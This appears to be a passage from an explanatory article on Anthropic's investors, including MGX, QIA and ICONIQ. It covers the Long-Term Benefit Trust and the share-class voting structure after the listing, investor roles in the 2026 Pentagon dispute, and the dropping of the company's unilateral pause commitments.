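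The Intercept wrote that the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited, because MGX had invested late. The listing suggests a larger stake. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that this would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders.

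MGX's gain gives a rough idea of how many shares it held. A stake cannot gain more than it is worth, so MGX held at least 206 million shares, or 1.5% of the company. If it paid no more on average than the Series H price, it held at most about 523 million, or 3.9%. ICONIQ's estimated 289 million shares fall within that range. Its estimated gain at the same price was about $22 billion, so Abu Dhabi has done about as well from Anthropic as the firm that led the Series F.

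Much of MGX's gain probably comes from shares it acquired before 2026. To gain $20 billion on Series G shares alone, it would have had to invest about $7.3 billion, nearly a quarter of a round with dozens of investors. Varghese reports that MGX already held a stake when it co-led that round. Mubadala may have transferred to MGX the shares it bought from FTX, though no public source confirms this. Those shares cost less than $884 million and, after the stock split, would number about 167 million, worth $16.2 billion at the first-day close. If the transfer happened, most of Abu Dhabi's gain came from a 2024 sale that brought Anthropic no money. Otherwise, Mubadala may have a large gain separate from MGX's.

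### Did the investors gain influence?

There is no public evidence that QIA or MGX asked Anthropic to change a policy, or that Anthropic changed one for them. After both had invested, Anthropic kept arguing that democracies should lead in AI. None of the large computing agreements it described in the Series H announcement was with a Gulf company.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because soft power would mostly show up as things Anthropic chose not to do or say, which outsiders rarely see. The May policy paper concentrated on China and did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. That would be consistent with Anthropic avoiding offense to an investor, but also with it considering China the only authoritarian state able to compete at the frontier. A better test is whether Anthropic still opposes large AI data centers in the Gulf as openly as it did before the memo.

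The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that MGX and G42 had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. The records do not show what staff use it for, or whether that use is connected to the investment. Many companies use Claude without owning a stake in Anthropic. Still, when a company's chair runs an intelligence service, how the company uses Claude matters more than who made money on the shares. Anthropic declined to comment on the article, and MGX did not respond.

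Anthropic needs any particular investor less now that it is listed and can sell shares to the public. This weakens the soft power objection for the future but does not remove it, since a company with $800 billion of commitments may want large private investors again.

### What ICONIQ's lead changed

Amodei's memo shows that Anthropic decided to seek Gulf money. As lead, ICONIQ negotiated the terms that QIA then accepted. If a Gulf fund had led the round, it would have been better placed to ask for special rights. No source shows that ICONIQ chose or screened the other investors, or had a view on whether QIA should take part. The critics have directed their objections at Anthropic. Five months later, in the Series G, MGX had the same rank as ICONIQ.

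An American lead investor may also have invested foreign money. In 2023 Sanabil, an investment company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, published a list of the firms in which it was a limited partner. Fortune (2023) reproduced the list, which includes ICONIQ Capital as well as Coatue, General Atlantic and Insight Partners, all of which invested in the Series F. It also includes Dragoneer and Greenoaks, two of the four firms that led the Series H.

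The list does not identify the ICONIQ fund, and Sanabil may have invested in one that never bought Anthropic shares. If Sanabil's fund did buy them, the Saudi state has profited from Anthropic despite the company's refusal in 2024. It would have gained very little influence, because limited partners do not vote a fund's shares. Anthropic would have found such an indirect investment hard to prevent, since venture firms usually keep their limited partners' names confidential.

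## Whether investors such as ICONIQ influence Anthropic's governance

Anthropic's case that investors do not control it rests on who elects its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of them, and the founders control nearly every other vote. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In the blog post *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026), a daily user of Claude, concluded from the prospectus that investors had bought a share of future profits but no real say. On this view, ICONIQ can give advice or eventually sell its shares, but it cannot make Anthropic do anything.

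Others think that a company in constant need of money will accommodate its investors, whoever holds the votes. Investors don't have to make threats, because executives already know which decisions would make the next funding round harder. Amodei accepted a version of this argument when he warned his staff about the soft power of Gulf investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School expect the Trust's members to back down if investors object strongly enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies at AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

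### How stockholders could change the Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, at the close of its Series C. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes Class T, a new class of stock that only the Trust holds and that lets its five trustees elect and remove some directors. At first they could elect one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this number would rise to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

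Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the details were unclear. If a few big investors could reach the required majority, they could strip the Trust of its power if it acted against them.

Stein-Perlman later obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A change to the Trust's powers in the charter needed one of the following:

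- 85% of all voting power, leaving out the Trust's own stock
- 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other preferred stock that carried votes

Three-quarters of the board also had to agree, so once the Trust had elected most of the directors, they could block such a change.

ICONIQ's Series F shares counted towards these thresholds only if they carried votes, because the charter excluded non-voting preferred stock. ICONIQ has not said whether its shares carried votes. They probably did, since business partners such as Amazon and Google held most of Anthropic's non-voting stock at the listing.

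Even with votes, ICONIQ could not have decided the matter, because blocking the first route took more than 15% of the voting power, far more than its estimated stake. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own about 1.7 billion, more than a fifth of the ordinary voting stock after the listing. If their share of the votes was at least as large before the listing, they could have blocked both routes by acting together.

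This weakens Fried and Reiter's argument, which Gioino (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. They start from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's arrangement is better because investors have a "kill switch". They argue that trustees who know a supermajority can remove them will not go too far. But if the founders could block both routes, investors could use the switch only when the founders agreed with them.

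The agreement that governs the Trust may have contained another route for shareholder influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found no way in the September 2026 charter for shareholders to override the Trust without its consent. The writer inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Two years earlier, Stein-Perlman had similarly found the charter mildly reassuring but thought the crucial answers were in a document outsiders couldn't read.

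### The investors' seat on the board

Before the listing, investors holding voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the only venture firm known to have had a board seat. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The Trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026.

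The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but in early October it had not filled the seat that would have given it one. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote.

An earlier charter had given the investors' director more power. For matters listed in a confidential agreement, the board could need either that director's approval or the votes of 61% of the directors. Three directors elected by the Trust, on a board of five, would have fallen just short at 60%. Anthropic had removed this rule from the charter by September 2026, though loops thought the confidential agreement probably still gave the director some powers. If ICONIQ held voting preferred stock, it had a vote on who filled the investors' seat. No public record shows a closer connection between ICONIQ and the board.

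### Who votes since the listing

At the listing, the investors' preferred stock became common stock, and Anthropic introduced new voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors |
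| A | Public shareholders, the founders and probably ICONIQ | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

The Class F share wins any general vote by itself, so Class A holders, according to the prospectus, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Investors therefore lost formal power at the listing, including the director they had been guaranteed.

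The founders' control has two exceptions. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. In either case, large Class A shareholders such as ICONIQ would have some influence over general matters, but still none over the Trust's four directors.

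Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the Trust. The filing's cover page is consistent with this reading, since employees hold a special class of stock that votes on "certain limited matters". But it does not list those matters, so it does not confirm that they include changing the Trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports only that changing the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

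If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to overrule the Trust have a financial interest in Anthropic. At the $83 offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Many employees also own shares. Founders and employees could want faster growth for the same reasons as ICONIQ, even if ICONIQ doesn't ask for it.

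The Trust's independence also depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Frazier also found no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The Trust elects most of the directors, but this gives it limited power over decisions that executives don't bring to the board.

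### How many votes ICONIQ has

A rough estimate of ICONIQ's voting weight starts from its reported 1.8% of the company. Suppose all of that is Class A stock, and that the only shares without votes are those of Amazon and Google. Zinner gives their holdings, from the final prospectus, as 14.6% and 13.4%, which leaves 72% of the stock with votes. Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote, so ICONIQ would have:

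(1.8 / 72) × 49.9% ≈ 1.2%

This is too low. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 6.5% of the stock without votes, and other business partners hold Class N shares as well. The 1.8% figure is also a share of a total that includes stock options and other shares Anthropic had not yet issued, which cannot vote. It is more accurate to compare ICONIQ's estimated 289 million shares with the number of Class A shares, of which they would be about 3.7%:

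3.7% × 49.9% ≈ 1.8%

The match with ICONIQ's 1.8% stake is a coincidence. Because the size of that stake is uncertain, the true figure could be from about 1.5% to 2.3%, or zero if ICONIQ unexpectedly holds Class N. None of these numbers would change the result of a vote while the founders agree with one another.

### Money with conditions attached

Some of Anthropic's backers have power that does not come from their shares. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner describes similar contracts with suppliers, which set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. These contracts do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

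There is no public sign that ICONIQ has a contract like this. Before the listing, its main leverage was that it could decline to invest again or discourage others from investing. That threat was weak while investors were competing for shares, but it could have become serious if Anthropic had fallen out with a large customer or the government.

### The Pentagon dispute

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon wanted four AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. Talks broke down on February 27. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models within six months, and the Pentagon moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Defense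 Secretary Pete Hegseth said this would require every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority to go beyond defense contracts.

The military contract was worth only about $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). The wider ban threatened Anthropic much more because businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that investors had put more than $60 billion into the company, half of it in the previous month.

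ICONIQ and Lightspeed, another venture firm, had been in contact with Anthropic's executives during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). One of the sources said the two firms were discussing possible solutions with other investors. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

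The investors who spoke to Reuters supported Anthropic but wanted a settlement that avoided the wider ban. Some blamed Amodei for antagonizing Pentagon officials. Others thought he could not give in without alienating employees and the customers his stance had attracted. No source describes what ICONIQ proposed or reports that it asked Anthropic to drop either of its own bans.

ICONIQ was also not the most influential investor. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei and separately met Hegseth. When Anthropic came up in that meeting, Jassy declined to take its side, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Several other investors said nothing publicly, and one told Semafor that speaking up might make matters worse.

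Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which Amodei said it could not accept "in good conscience," and promised to challenge any supply-chain designation in court. On March 3, Amodei told investors that he would keep looking for a solution. ICONIQ continued to support Anthropic despite the dispute, co-leading its Series H less than three months later.

This is good evidence that ICONIQ had access to Anthropic's leaders and used it, and that anxious investors could not quickly change a policy Amodei cared about. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if standing firm were clearly bad for business. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in a few weeks, and Claude was the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store, so giving in might have hurt the business more than it helped.

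### The end of the pause commitments

In February 2026, the month the talks broke down, Anthropic changed course on a different safety question by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. It had committed to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them, even if its competitors carried on. Anthropic explained that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

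There is no public evidence that ICONIQ or any other investor asked for the change. The timing is consistent with investor influence, because Anthropic raised $30 billion in its Series G that month and a promise to stop work is a risk for anyone paying for fast growth. But Anthropic's explanation closely resembles Amodei's reasoning about Gulf money in July 2025, when he argued for a rule that bound every company but would not follow it alone. Competition with other AI developers could have led to the same decision without any pressure from shareholders.

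The two causes are hard to separate completely, since Anthropic needs so much capital largely because its competitors are spending so much. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus: Anthropic would not slow down alone, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI research. He also thought Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the document, to sound more like a normal company. That is a plausible example of investors affecting what Anthropic says, though a prospectus is a poor guide to what the company would do in an emergency.

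The founders' letter in the prospectus is more reassuring. Vonk reports that the founders kept the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Their example was a model that Anthropic at first held back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. An option is weaker than a commitment, because outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic has failed to use it.

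Anthropic's spending commitments may now discourage a pause more than any shareholder does. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it, so it could probably afford a short pause, but a long one would threaten the revenue it needs to pay for the remaining commitments.
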